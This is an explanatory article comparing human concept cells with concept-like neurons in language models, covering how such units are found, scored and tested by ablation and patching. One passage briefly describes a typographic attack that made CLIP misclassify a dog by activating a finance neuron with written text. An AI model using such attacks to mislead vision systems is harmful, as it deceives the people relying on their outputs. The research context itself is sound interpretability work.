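# Concept-like units in large language models: how they are found and what they show about stored knowledge

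## What is a concept cell, and what would be its counterpart in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It consists of many simple units, each of which computes a number for every word or word fragment the model reads. Some units produce a high number only when the text concerns one recognisable thing, such as a person, a city or a programming language. Other concepts can be detected only from a combination of units. Researchers look for concept-like units because nobody has fully worked out how a trained model stores what it has learned. A unit that responds to Paris seems a sensible place to start looking for what the model has stored about Paris.

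A concept cell is a human brain cell that responds to one person, place or thing across photographs, drawings, written names and speech. Neuroscientists discovered concept cells by recording brain cells, and the discovery inspired much of the work on language models. That work also takes its approach from neuroscience, where researchers learn what a cell does by recording it, stimulating it, and studying what patients lose when injury destroys the tissue around it.

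### The recordings from epilepsy patients

Researchers can rarely record single cells in a living human brain, and most of their opportunities come from epilepsy surgery. When drugs fail to control a patient's seizures and scans don't show where they begin, surgeons implant thin electrodes for about a week to record where the next ones start. During that week, researchers can use wires placed next to individual neurons to record their activity while the patient looks at pictures on a laptop.

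Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, worked with eight such patients. Each electrode ended in a bundle of nine micro-wires, eight for recording and one for reference. The electrodes were placed solely according to clinical need, in the hippocampus, the amygdala and two neighbouring areas of cortex. All of these are in the medial temporal lobe, which is essential for forming memories.

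In a morning screening session, the patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview about the patient's interests. The team identified the pictures that had set off at least one unit, and in a later session showed the patient three to eight different views of each of those subjects. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each, in shuffled order. A response counted only if it exceeded the unit's average baseline firing by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

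Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and a typical responsive unit reacted to under 3% of the pictures shown. (A "unit" here is whatever the software could separate out of the electrical signal. Only 343 of the 993 were single cells, and the rest mixed the spikes of several.)

The team then tested for invariance, meaning a response to the person and not to one particular photograph. For a unit that seemed to respond to Jennifer Aniston, for example, they treated all her pictures as targets and all other pictures as distractors. They moved a firing threshold from high to low and plotted the share of targets above it against the share of distractors above it. The area under that curve is 1 if every target produces more firing than every distractor, and about 0.5 if the unit's firing doesn't distinguish the two groups. They repeated the calculation for 99 randomly chosen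 sets of pictures and counted a unit as invariant if its real area was larger than all 99. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 were invariant: 38 for people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for foods.

The best-known concept cell was in a patient's left hippocampus. It fired about five spikes to each of seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston by herself, was nearly silent otherwise, and had a perfect score of 1.00. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the written words "Halle Berry". A third recording, from a multi-unit, showed responses to the Sydney Opera House and to a Baha'i temple that the patient had mistaken for it. The two buildings look somewhat alike, so visual similarity could explain those responses, but it can't explain why the multi-unit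 also fired to the words "Sydney Opera".

Only eight of the 132 responsive units reacted selectively to both a person and that person's written name. Later recordings also found responses to spoken names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a 2009 report of a hippocampal neuron that fired in response to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also fired, more weakly, in response to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

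### Why there is no single Jennifer Aniston cell

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a made-up story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students in the late 1960s. In the story, a surgeon erases the concept of "mother" from a patient's brain by cutting out the several thousand cells that represent it, and then moves on to grandmothers. The strict definition of a grandmother cell is narrower, because it requires a single cell that alone represents one concept.

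Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the strict form in the paper that introduced the Aniston cell. Some of their units responded to more than one person or object. They also found matching pictures more easily than the strict form would predict, given that a half-hour session covers only a tiny fraction of the things a patient could recognise.

The medial temporal lobe holds on the order of a billion neurons. Pairing the 993 recorded units with about 94 pictures gives roughly 93,000 chances for a match. If each concept had exactly one cell among a billion, the chance of finding even one match in the study would be about one in ten thousand. The team found dozens, so a great many cells must respond to each concept.

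A similar calculation suggests that each cell responds to several concepts. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 different things and each cell stands for just one of them, 94 pictures should activate fewer than 1% of the cells, but 13% responded. Part of that gap arises because the researchers favoured subjects that the patient knew well and that had already drawn a response. But there is also direct evidence, since eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. The day after its discovery, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Another cell responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda.

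In these examples, the extra concepts are related to the original one. The grandmother-cell theory would predict little if a cell's concept could be redefined to fit each new result, for instance by saying that the cell represents "actresses from *Friends*".

### How many cells, and how many concepts

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used this reasoning to make an estimate in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They defined sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all stimuli to which a cell responds. If a person can recognise *U* things, a strict grandmother cell responds to only one of them, so *a* = 1/*U*. In a fully distributed code, each cell responds to about half of all stimuli, so *a* is about 1/2.

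Their method is Bayesian. Start by treating every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a cell then responds to *s* out of *S* pictures, the probability of each value becomes proportional to

$$a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}.$$

A cell that stays silent through 100 pictures lowers the estimate but can't bring it to zero, because the cell might have responded to a picture that wasn't shown. Waydo and colleagues extended the formula to whole sessions, so that silent cells counted too, and applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions. The best estimate was 0.54%, with a likely range of 0.2% to 1%. At that rate, a typical stimulus would activate about five million of a billion neurons, and each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of 10,000 to 30,000 recognisable things. A 2008 analysis by Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried gave a similar result of about two active cells per thousand for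 a familiar item.

The model's weakness is its assumption that all the cells share one value of *a*. If that value is 0.54%, an average session should contain about 16 responsive units. The real sessions contained about eight, and those eight responded to almost as many pictures as the model predicted for 16, so a few cells produced most of the responses.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested that assumption on a later data set and found that a single shared sparseness fits extremely badly. A model with two populations fits the hippocampus well, with 7% of cells responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% responding to only about 0.1%. Under the same guess of 10,000 to 30,000 recognisable things, each cell in the first group would respond to hundreds of concepts, and each cell in the second to perhaps 10 to 30. An experiment with 100 pictures mostly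 detects cells in the first group, so the cells reported in papers are a biased sample. The figure for the second group is inferred from a statistical model, and nobody has observed one of those cells responding to that many concepts.

Waydo and colleagues also suggested that the cells might signal that something is familiar or recent, rather than which thing it is. Each cell might then respond to only a few of the several hundred items the memory system is currently tracking, though millions of cells would still fire for each item.

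### Localist, sparse and distributed codes

These numbers bear on an older argument about how networks represent things. In a localist code, each entity has its own dedicated unit. In a distributed code, each entity corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities. A sparse code is a distributed code in which only a small fraction of the units are active at once. The estimates above suggest that the medial temporal lobe has a very sparse code.

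The labels "localist" and "distributed" only make sense relative to a list of entities. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, illustrate this with a classic model of reading that has one layer of units for letters and another for words. The letter layer is localist for letters but distributed for words, because "time" activates four letter units and many other words also activate each of those units.

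Their paper was a reply to the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had argued in 2009 that highly selective neurons make localist theories biologically plausible. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers restates the version he defends, in which a neuron codes for one familiar category, such as a well-known person or a word. The neuron may respond weakly to similar things, and recognition happens when its firing passes a threshold. Several neurons may code for the same category.

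Plaut and McClelland objected that a brain has too few neurons to give one to every possible entity, down to a particular tulip on McClelland's dining table. Bowers answered convincingly that the theory covers only things a person can already identify, so a general tulip cell is enough unless McClelland can tell that tulip from others. Chang and Tsao found in 2017 that monkey neurons represent human faces by position along about 50 dimensions of appearance. Bowers criticizes this study on the same grounds, because the monkeys had never met the people whose faces they saw. *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells* (2019) extends the criticism to a series of experiments with unfamiliar stimuli.

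Plaut and McClelland have a stronger argument about the human recordings, though. An experiment can only show that a cell is selective among the stimuli presented. One often-cited monkey neuron responded strongly to one face out of 27, and it was the only one of 850 neurons to do so, but nobody knows whether it would have responded to other faces. Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli per human cell might all be views of the same person. Plaut and McClelland pointed out that this can't be right, because if a cell responds to 0.2% of all stimuli and those are all the same thing, the patient's world contains at most 500 things.

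The reply's most useful point is its distinction between activity and knowledge. Activity is which units fire for a given input. Knowledge is stored in the strengths of the connections, which determine what will fire. In the reading model, the fact that "time" is a word is stored only in the connections between one word unit and its letters. If that unit is deleted, the model no longer treats "time" as a word, even though the input still activates many other units. Recording activity therefore doesn't show how concentrated the knowledge is.

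*Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) argues that selective cells have little or no effect on recognition. Its main evidence is a 2002 study of monkeys by Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels, who found neurons finely tuned to particular categories. Leaving those neurons out of the analysis made no difference to how well the remaining activity separated the categories. The paper adds that there are no reported patients who lost the ability to recognise just one familiar thing. Neither point is conclusive. Leaving a neuron out of an analysis doesn't show what would happen if it were removed from the brain, and if millions of scattered cells share each concept, no natural injury would destroy exactly those cells.

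### Newer recordings of words and stories

Pictures of celebrities are a narrow set of stimuli, and recent studies have turned to language. Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, recorded neurons in the frontal and temporal cortex while patients held ordinary conversations. They used language-processing models to label the grammar and meaning of each sentence and looked for neurons whose firing followed the labels. Some neurons tracked parts of speech or the grammatical relation between words, and others tracked the larger structure of the sentence. The study covered eight patients, 579 neurons and nearly 2,000 sentences, according to a Chinese news report, *大脑如何构建句子？* (季, 2026). About 9.2% of the neurons were tuned to part of speech, and very few handled both syntax and meaning. So single neurons can specialise in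 linguistic functions as well as in things, but only the group as a whole captures a particular word in a particular sentence.

In *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of neurons in the hippocampus, where the Aniston cell was found, while patients listened to stories. Unlike the Aniston cell, individual neurons responded to several unrelated categories of meaning, and the joint activity of many neurons reflected the meaning of a word in context. According to a Russian news report by Губайловский, *Исследование, основанное на модели LLM, показало, как клетки мозга кодируют значение слов*, what appears to be the same work came out in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026, with ten patients.

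This may not be a real contradiction. The picture studies count only large bursts of firing, while a statistical model of firing during speech can also pick up small, graded changes. Magyar and Collins had already warned about this kind of mismatch. They noted that a rival definition of sparseness gives values of 30% to 40% because it mostly measures variation among weak responses. The same cell could respond weakly to many things and strongly to a few. The stimuli also differ, since most words in a story do not refer to a specific individual like Jennifer Aniston.

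Other recordings from human neurons support the original finding. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, patients learned two different stories about the same person or place, and 97% of the neurons that responded to that person or place did so regardless of the story. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients and found largely separate groups of neurons for the item in a picture and for the context of the task.

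### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An unusual surname may take several tokens. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still like because it is easy to study.

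That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps and updates at each token position. The model then passes it through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small). Each layer has two parts, and each part reads the residual stream and adds its output to it.

Attention moves information between positions. If "Jennifer Aniston" appears in a sentence and "she" appears later, attention can carry information from the name to the pronoun. The feed-forward layer (or MLP) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

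The feed-forward layer is where the neurons are. Leaving out a constant term, and writing *x* for the residual stream after a routine rescaling, its output is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,v_i,\qquad a_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

Each *i* in this sum is one neuron. Its input vector *kᵢ* acts as a template, and the product *kᵢ* · *x* is large when the residual stream matches it. The offset *bᵢ* and the function σ, which maps low values to roughly zero, turn this product into the neuron's activation *aᵢ*. The neuron then multiplies its output vector *vᵢ* by *aᵢ* and adds the result to the residual stream. Training sets *kᵢ*, *bᵢ* and *vᵢ*, and afterwards only the activation changes from token to token. Many newer models compute the activation by matching the residual stream against two templates and multiplying the results, but the sum keeps the same form. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons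 in each layer, 36,864 in total.

A direction is more general than a neuron. Any vector *d* with as many entries as the residual stream picks out a direction, and *x* · *d* measures how far the stream points along it. Each *vᵢ* is a direction that a single neuron can write, but the combined output of fifty neurons can point in a direction that matches none of their individual output vectors. Directions can also be defined over the list of activations (*a*₁, …, *aₘ*), as weighted mixtures of entries that each correspond to one neuron. Because directions can overlap, a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

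The closest counterpart of a concept cell in a language model is a neuron whose activation is high when the text mentions one entity, under any spelling or nickname, and low otherwise. Researchers call this an entity cell. The different wordings correspond to the different photographs of one person that activate a concept cell. A looser counterpart is a direction in the model's activation space that tracks the entity in the same way, although no single neuron does.

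The formula also makes the distinction between activity and knowledge precise. The activation *aᵢ* is activity, while the vectors *kᵢ* and *vᵢ* are connection strengths, where the knowledge would have to be. If a neuron turns on for every mention of Aniston, we can tell that its template detects her but not what the neuron contributes, because that depends on *vᵢ* and on what later layers do with it. The neuron might supply facts about her career, or only make the next token more likely to be a surname.

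### What changes when the brain is a file

A language model is far easier to study than a patient's brain. The 2005 team recorded about a thousand units out of a billion, for half an hour at a time, and could not be sure that the cell they recorded in the afternoon was the one they had found in the morning. Anyone with a model's weights can record all of its neurons at once, on millions of sentences, and return to exactly the same neuron a year later. The objection that a cell might also respond to a face nobody tested is therefore much weaker for a model's neurons, but it still partly applies because no one can feed a model every possible text.

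A run is also repeatable, because the same weights and text give the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Randomness normally enters only when the program picks the next token from the scores, and a researcher can turn this randomness off. Brain researchers, by contrast, show each picture six times because the same neuron gives a different number of spikes each time.

The biggest difference from the brain is that a researcher can change any unit in a language model and leave everything else alone. Setting one neuron's activation to zero and running the same sentence again directly tests whether that neuron matters. The monkey researchers could only approximate this test by deleting data. The method is also much more precise than a brain injury, which destroys nearby tissue too. A researcher who has the model's weights can run the experiment in seconds and then undo the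 change.

When researchers have full access to a model's tens of thousands of neurons, some neurons will look selective for Jennifer Aniston on any short list of sentences just by chance. The epilepsy researchers had a milder form of this problem.

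## How do researchers find a unit for a concept and test whether it matters?

Suppose we want to find a neuron for Paris. We collect sentences that mention Paris and sentences that don't, run the model on all of them, and record every neuron's activation. Then we score each neuron by how well its activation separates the two groups, and check the best scorers on new sentences. The epilepsy researchers did roughly the same thing with photographs.

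As with brain cells, researchers can't tell whether the activation matters just by recording it, so they next change it and see what happens to the model's output.

### Choosing texts and recording activations

The comparison texts matter as much as the texts about the concept. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a search for a politician neuron. If the comparison texts are random words, a neuron that responds to any person will look like a politician neuron, because hardly any random words are names. If they are the names of other people, a neuron that responds to anything political, such as "The Democratic Party", will also look like one. A search for a Paris neuron has the same problem, so its comparison texts ought to include other capitals, other French topics and probably some uses of "Paris" that don't mean the city, such as "Paris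 Hilton".

We also have to decide where to record, since a neuron has a separate activation at every token. For a name of several tokens, the last token is a sensible choice. We can also take the average or maximum over a whole passage, which works even if we don't know where the neuron fires but tells us less about what it responds to. For example, we can't tell a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns by its average over a French passage.

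### Scoring selectivity

A common score is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_0^2)/2}}$$

Here μ₁ and *s*₁ are the average and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on the Paris texts, and μ₀ and *s*₀ are the same for the others. The denominator is the pooled standard deviation for two groups of equal size. If a neuron averages 3 on Paris texts and 1 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, its d′ is 2. When both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d′ of 1 means that a random Paris text produces a higher activation than a random other text 76% of the time. The figure is 92% for a d′ of 2 and 98% for a d′ of 3. This percentage is the area under the curve, the measure Quian Quiroga's team used to test the Aniston cell.

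Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used a slightly different measure, borrowed from neuroscience. It takes a neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, subtracts its average activation over all other classes, and divides by the sum of the two averages. The result is 0 if the neuron's average activation is the same for all classes and 1 if it is active for only one class. The index ignores how strong the activation is, so a neuron that averages 0.01 for one class and zero for everything else scores 1.

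Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "this text is French", from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, while a *k*-sparse probe can use only *k* of them. Trying every set of *k* neurons would take too long, so the team first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with the label and text without it. They then narrowed these down, either with an exact search or by repeatedly training a probe and dropping the neurons with the smallest weights. When *k* = 1, this leaves the single neuron that best predicts the label.

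If one neuron is a poor guide to whether a concept is present but three together are a good one, the concept may be in superposition, meaning that it is spread over neurons that each respond to many things. It may also be a compound of simpler concepts. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom a model could represent with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer.

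They scored their probes on held-out texts by precision, the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of real examples that it identifies. The F1 score combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum. High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, while the reverse suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns.

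These scores can be misleadingly high when the concept is rare. If a neuron fires on every mention of Paris and on 0.1% of all other tokens, its precision is 99.9% on a test with equal numbers of both. In ordinary text, where perhaps one token in 10,000 mentions Paris, about ten of every eleven activations would be unrelated to Paris. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they had barely affected the score.

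### Two early finds

In the best-known early discovery, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network only on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte of text, which is usually one character. A recurrent network is an older design than the transformer, and this one kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 units. The team then trained a classifier on those units to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero, and found that one unit was especially useful for telling them apart.

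A threshold on the sentiment neuron alone correctly classified 92.30% of film reviews from the site IMDB. A classifier with access to all 4,096 units got 92.88%, so the other 4,095 added almost nothing. The team also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews, and the reviews came out mostly positive or mostly negative. The control wasn't perfect, and one review meant to be negative begins "Great little item." Still, the sentiment neuron is a stronger case than most because it passed both a recording test and an intervention test.

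A few years later, Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI found a neuron that looked much more like a concept cell. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), they studied CLIP, a vision system that learned to match pictures with captions. They found the "Spider-Man" neuron by looking at the pictures that activated it most. It responds to a photo of a spider, a picture of the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero in costume or in a drawing, much like the Halle Berry cell. They also used feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation as far as possible.

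OpenAI's own account of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, also describes a failed search. CLIP can often tell that a photo was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even which neighbourhood, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction in the model's activations or as some more complicated pattern. A model can therefore recognise something without having a neuron for it, so a list of its concept neurons doesn't reliably show what it knows.

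The same account describes a finance neuron in CLIP that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". By making this neuron fire, the team got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI presents this as an example of an attack that uses written text to activate CLIP's neurons. If text caused the misclassification, this is a weak test of the finance neuron, because dollar signs in a picture would activate other neurons too.

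### Why the top examples can mislead

The quickest way to guess what a neuron does is to read the ten or twenty texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this method can be badly misleading. They ran BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on more than 600,000 sentences from four collections and looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons.

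Looking at the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in just one collection of text can give a clear but wrong idea of what it responds to. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. The top sentences from one Wikipedia collection began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

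Two annotators then looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets that came from neurons and 82% of those that came from random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. The high rate for neurons is therefore not good evidence that neurons are meaningful. The average neuron also had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. If we pick any direction and take the sentences furthest along it, we will usually get a few neighbours from the edge of one cluster, and neighbours have something in common. (Their "neurons" were the 768 entries of BERT's final vector for a token that represents the whole sentence, and not MLP neurons. We should therefore be careful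 about applying the 80% figure to other models.)

MLP neurons can produce a similar illusion. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in a small model that fires on a very wide range of unrelated phrases. When they ran it on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". They also found neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. When they averaged each neuron's activation for each word in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons respond to anything about the sport, while the hockey neuron seems to respond to Canada.

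### How selective can a neuron look by luck?

Besides bad luck with the texts, the number of neurons is also a problem. Suppose a model has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in total, and we record their activations on ten texts about Paris and ten about other things. If every activation is noise from the same bell curve, so that no neuron has anything to do with Paris, what is the highest d′ we should expect to find?

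For a single neuron, the average of ten noisy values has a standard error of 1/√10 of the noise, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(2/10), or about 0.45. If we treat the pooled standard deviation as known, each neuron's d′ is therefore a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.45. The largest of 442,368 independent draws typically lies about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, so

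$$d'_{\text{best}}\approx 4.7\times 0.45\approx 2.1.$$

The real figure is higher because we have to estimate each neuron's spread from the same twenty texts. Some neurons will show too little spread by chance, which inflates their scores. The correct distribution is Student's *t* with 18 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than a bell curve. Its largest value in 442,368 draws is about 6.7, which gives a best d′ of about 3.0. Around 65 neurons would score above 2, and more than 8,000 would score above 1.

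A neuron that reaches a d′ of 3 by luck would look like a strong Paris neuron, but its score on twenty new texts will fall to around zero, usually between −0.5 and 0.5. Using more texts also helps, because with 100 per group the best score by luck is only about 0.7.

Many neurons are near zero most of the time and occasionally very high, and neurons tend to rise and fall together, so real activations don't follow independent bell curves. A safer way to measure how high a score luck alone can produce is to shuffle the labels of the real texts at random, repeat the whole search and record the best score, a few hundred times over. Held-out texts are still necessary, because even a truly selective neuron usually gets the top score partly by luck. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* and saw single-neuron d′ drop from about 6 to about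 2 on held-out data in a representative model.

### Ways of changing an activation

Once a neuron has passed these checks, we can find out whether it does anything. Since a neuron adds *a* times its output vector *v* to the residual stream, replacing its activation *a* with some other value *c* changes the stream by

$$(c-a)\,v.$$

The common interventions differ only in the choice of *c*.

| Intervention | Replacement value *c* | Effect |
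|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Removes everything the neuron adds, including any constant part |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over a reference set of texts | Removes what varies between texts and keeps the constant part |
| Resample ablation | The neuron's activation on another text | Replaces the information with information from that text |
| Negative ablation | A negative multiple of *a* | Pushes the output in the opposite direction |
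| Forced activation | A high value, on text that has nothing to do with the concept | Adds the neuron's signal where it doesn't belong |

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, but zero is not necessarily a neutral value. A neuron might have an activation near 5 on all ordinary text, with later layers adjusted to that value. Mean ablation avoids this problem by replacing the activation with its average over a reference set of texts. However, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the reference set. If every text in that set is about Paris, mean ablation leaves a Paris neuron active.

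Setting a unit to its average can also give it a value that it rarely takes. For example, the values of Radford's sentiment unit had two peaks, one for positive and one for negative reviews, and few reviews fell between them. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead use the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. At a dose of +1, the neuron keeps its normal activation, and at −1 it takes its activation from the opposite statement. A dose of 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron carries no information about which statement the model was given.

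Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. The midpoint is 3, and one unit of dose changes the activation by 2. Setting the neuron to zero then corresponds to a dose of −1.5, while the false statement corresponds to −1. Zeroing the neuron to remove the signal for "true" would therefore insert a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces.

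Negative ablation deliberately adds a reversed signal. It is useful when ordinary ablation has too small an effect to measure, but it is weaker evidence that the model depends on the neuron. The reversed signal itself may cause the damage, since a large enough push along almost any direction will disrupt some of the model's behavior.

### Values the model never produces

Training adjusts each layer to work on the residual streams that ordinary text produces, so layers can behave unpredictably outside that range. For example, a neuron in a later layer might fire only when the stream falls below −3 along some direction, which never happens with ordinary text. If a negative ablation pushes the stream to −4, that neuron fires and garbles the sentence, and we wrongly conclude that the neuron we ablated was essential.

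*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* describes a similar problem with zero ablation, in which zeroing an irrelevant part of the model can disturb a later, relevant part that reads the same residual stream. The 2024 paper found that preserving the model's performance under zero ablation required keeping more of the model. Forcing a very high activation causes a different problem. The model rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, so a huge addition along one direction shrinks everything else, including information about the rest of the sentence.

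*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions push a network outside its normal range. This can be harmless, but it sometimes changes the conclusion. Using only values that the neuron actually takes helps, but a normal activation for one neuron can still form an abnormal combination with the others. No replacement value always does little damage. In Morcos's image classifiers, setting a unit to its average did more damage than setting it to zero.

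### Necessary and sufficient

A neuron is necessary for an output if the model fails to produce the output without it. It is sufficient if restoring or inserting its activation alone is enough to produce the output. Ablation tests necessity and forced activation tests sufficiency, though only for the texts and activation values we try.

Patching tests whether an activation is necessary or sufficient for an answer. Researchers run the model on two texts, one that produces the answer and one that doesn't, and copy an activation from one run into the other. Copying from the failing run into the working one (noising) tests necessity, and copying in the other direction (denoising) tests sufficiency.

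The two tests can give different results for the same unit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with a small circuit that recognises the phrase "Nobel Peace". An attention head carries the information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron fires only if both words are present. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary, because breaking any of them stops the neuron from firing. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output has no effect while the second word is still wrong.

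Denoising missed parts that matter in that circuit, and noising misses them when neurons are redundant. Suppose neurons A and B both respond to Paris, and each adds 5 units along a "France" direction. A later neuron makes the model answer "France" whenever the total along that direction is at least 4 units.

With both neurons working, the total is 10 and the answer is "France". If we ablate either A or B, the total is 5 and the answer is still "France", so someone who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither affects the answer. But if we ablate both, the total is 0 and the answer disappears. And if we take a sentence that activates neither neuron and force A to its usual value, the total is 5 and the model answers "France". Each neuron is therefore sufficient and neither is necessary, but the model needs at least one of them. Testing every pair to find cases like this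 is impractical, because 442,368 neurons form about 98 billion pairs.

A successful insertion doesn't show that we have found the only mechanism, since other routes through the model may work equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns about this inference in particular.

Researchers can deal with redundancy by testing sets of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures, scaled so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every candidate unit ablated scores 0. Faithfulness is the score after mean-ablating everything except the chosen set, so a perfect set scores 1. Completeness is the score after ablating the chosen set and keeping everything else, so a perfect set scores 0. In our toy case, A alone would be perfectly faithful but not complete, because B can still produce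 the answer when A is ablated.

They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with a simple grammar task, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They used 300 sentence pairs to rank neurons by a gradient-based attribution score that is faster to compute than integrated gradients. On 40 held-out pairs, about 200 MLP neurons scored close to perfect on both measures.

### Does selectivity predict importance?

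If selective neurons matter most for classification, then ablating the most selective ones should reduce performance the most. Morcos and colleagues tested this in three image classifiers. They computed each unit's selectivity index, set the unit to zero, and measured how much worse the network became at classifying images.

In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it. The rank correlation was 0.095, where 1 would mean that removing a more selective unit always does more damage. In a network that recognises ten kinds of objects and animals, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, removing highly selective units again did no more damage than removing others.

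This is a strong reason not to treat selectivity as a measure of importance, but it doesn't show that selective units are useless. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time for this comparison, and the toy case shows that such a test can miss an important unit because of redundancy. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up that removed many units together and found selectivity to be mildly beneficial. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) mentions another, in which removing units that were more selective for the orientation of lines hurt performance more.

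Ablation can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity and found that the networks didn't need selectivity to perform well. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units seem to matter mainly early in training.

These were all image networks, with classes such as "dog" or "truck". In language models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were both selective and useful. In a model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, setting a single neuron selective for French to zero raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% and hardly affected other languages. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%, though that neuron may be just as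 selective.

### When the damage seems to repair itself

Large models can also mask damage in a less obvious way. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

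For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. But when the team ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 began to contribute much more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

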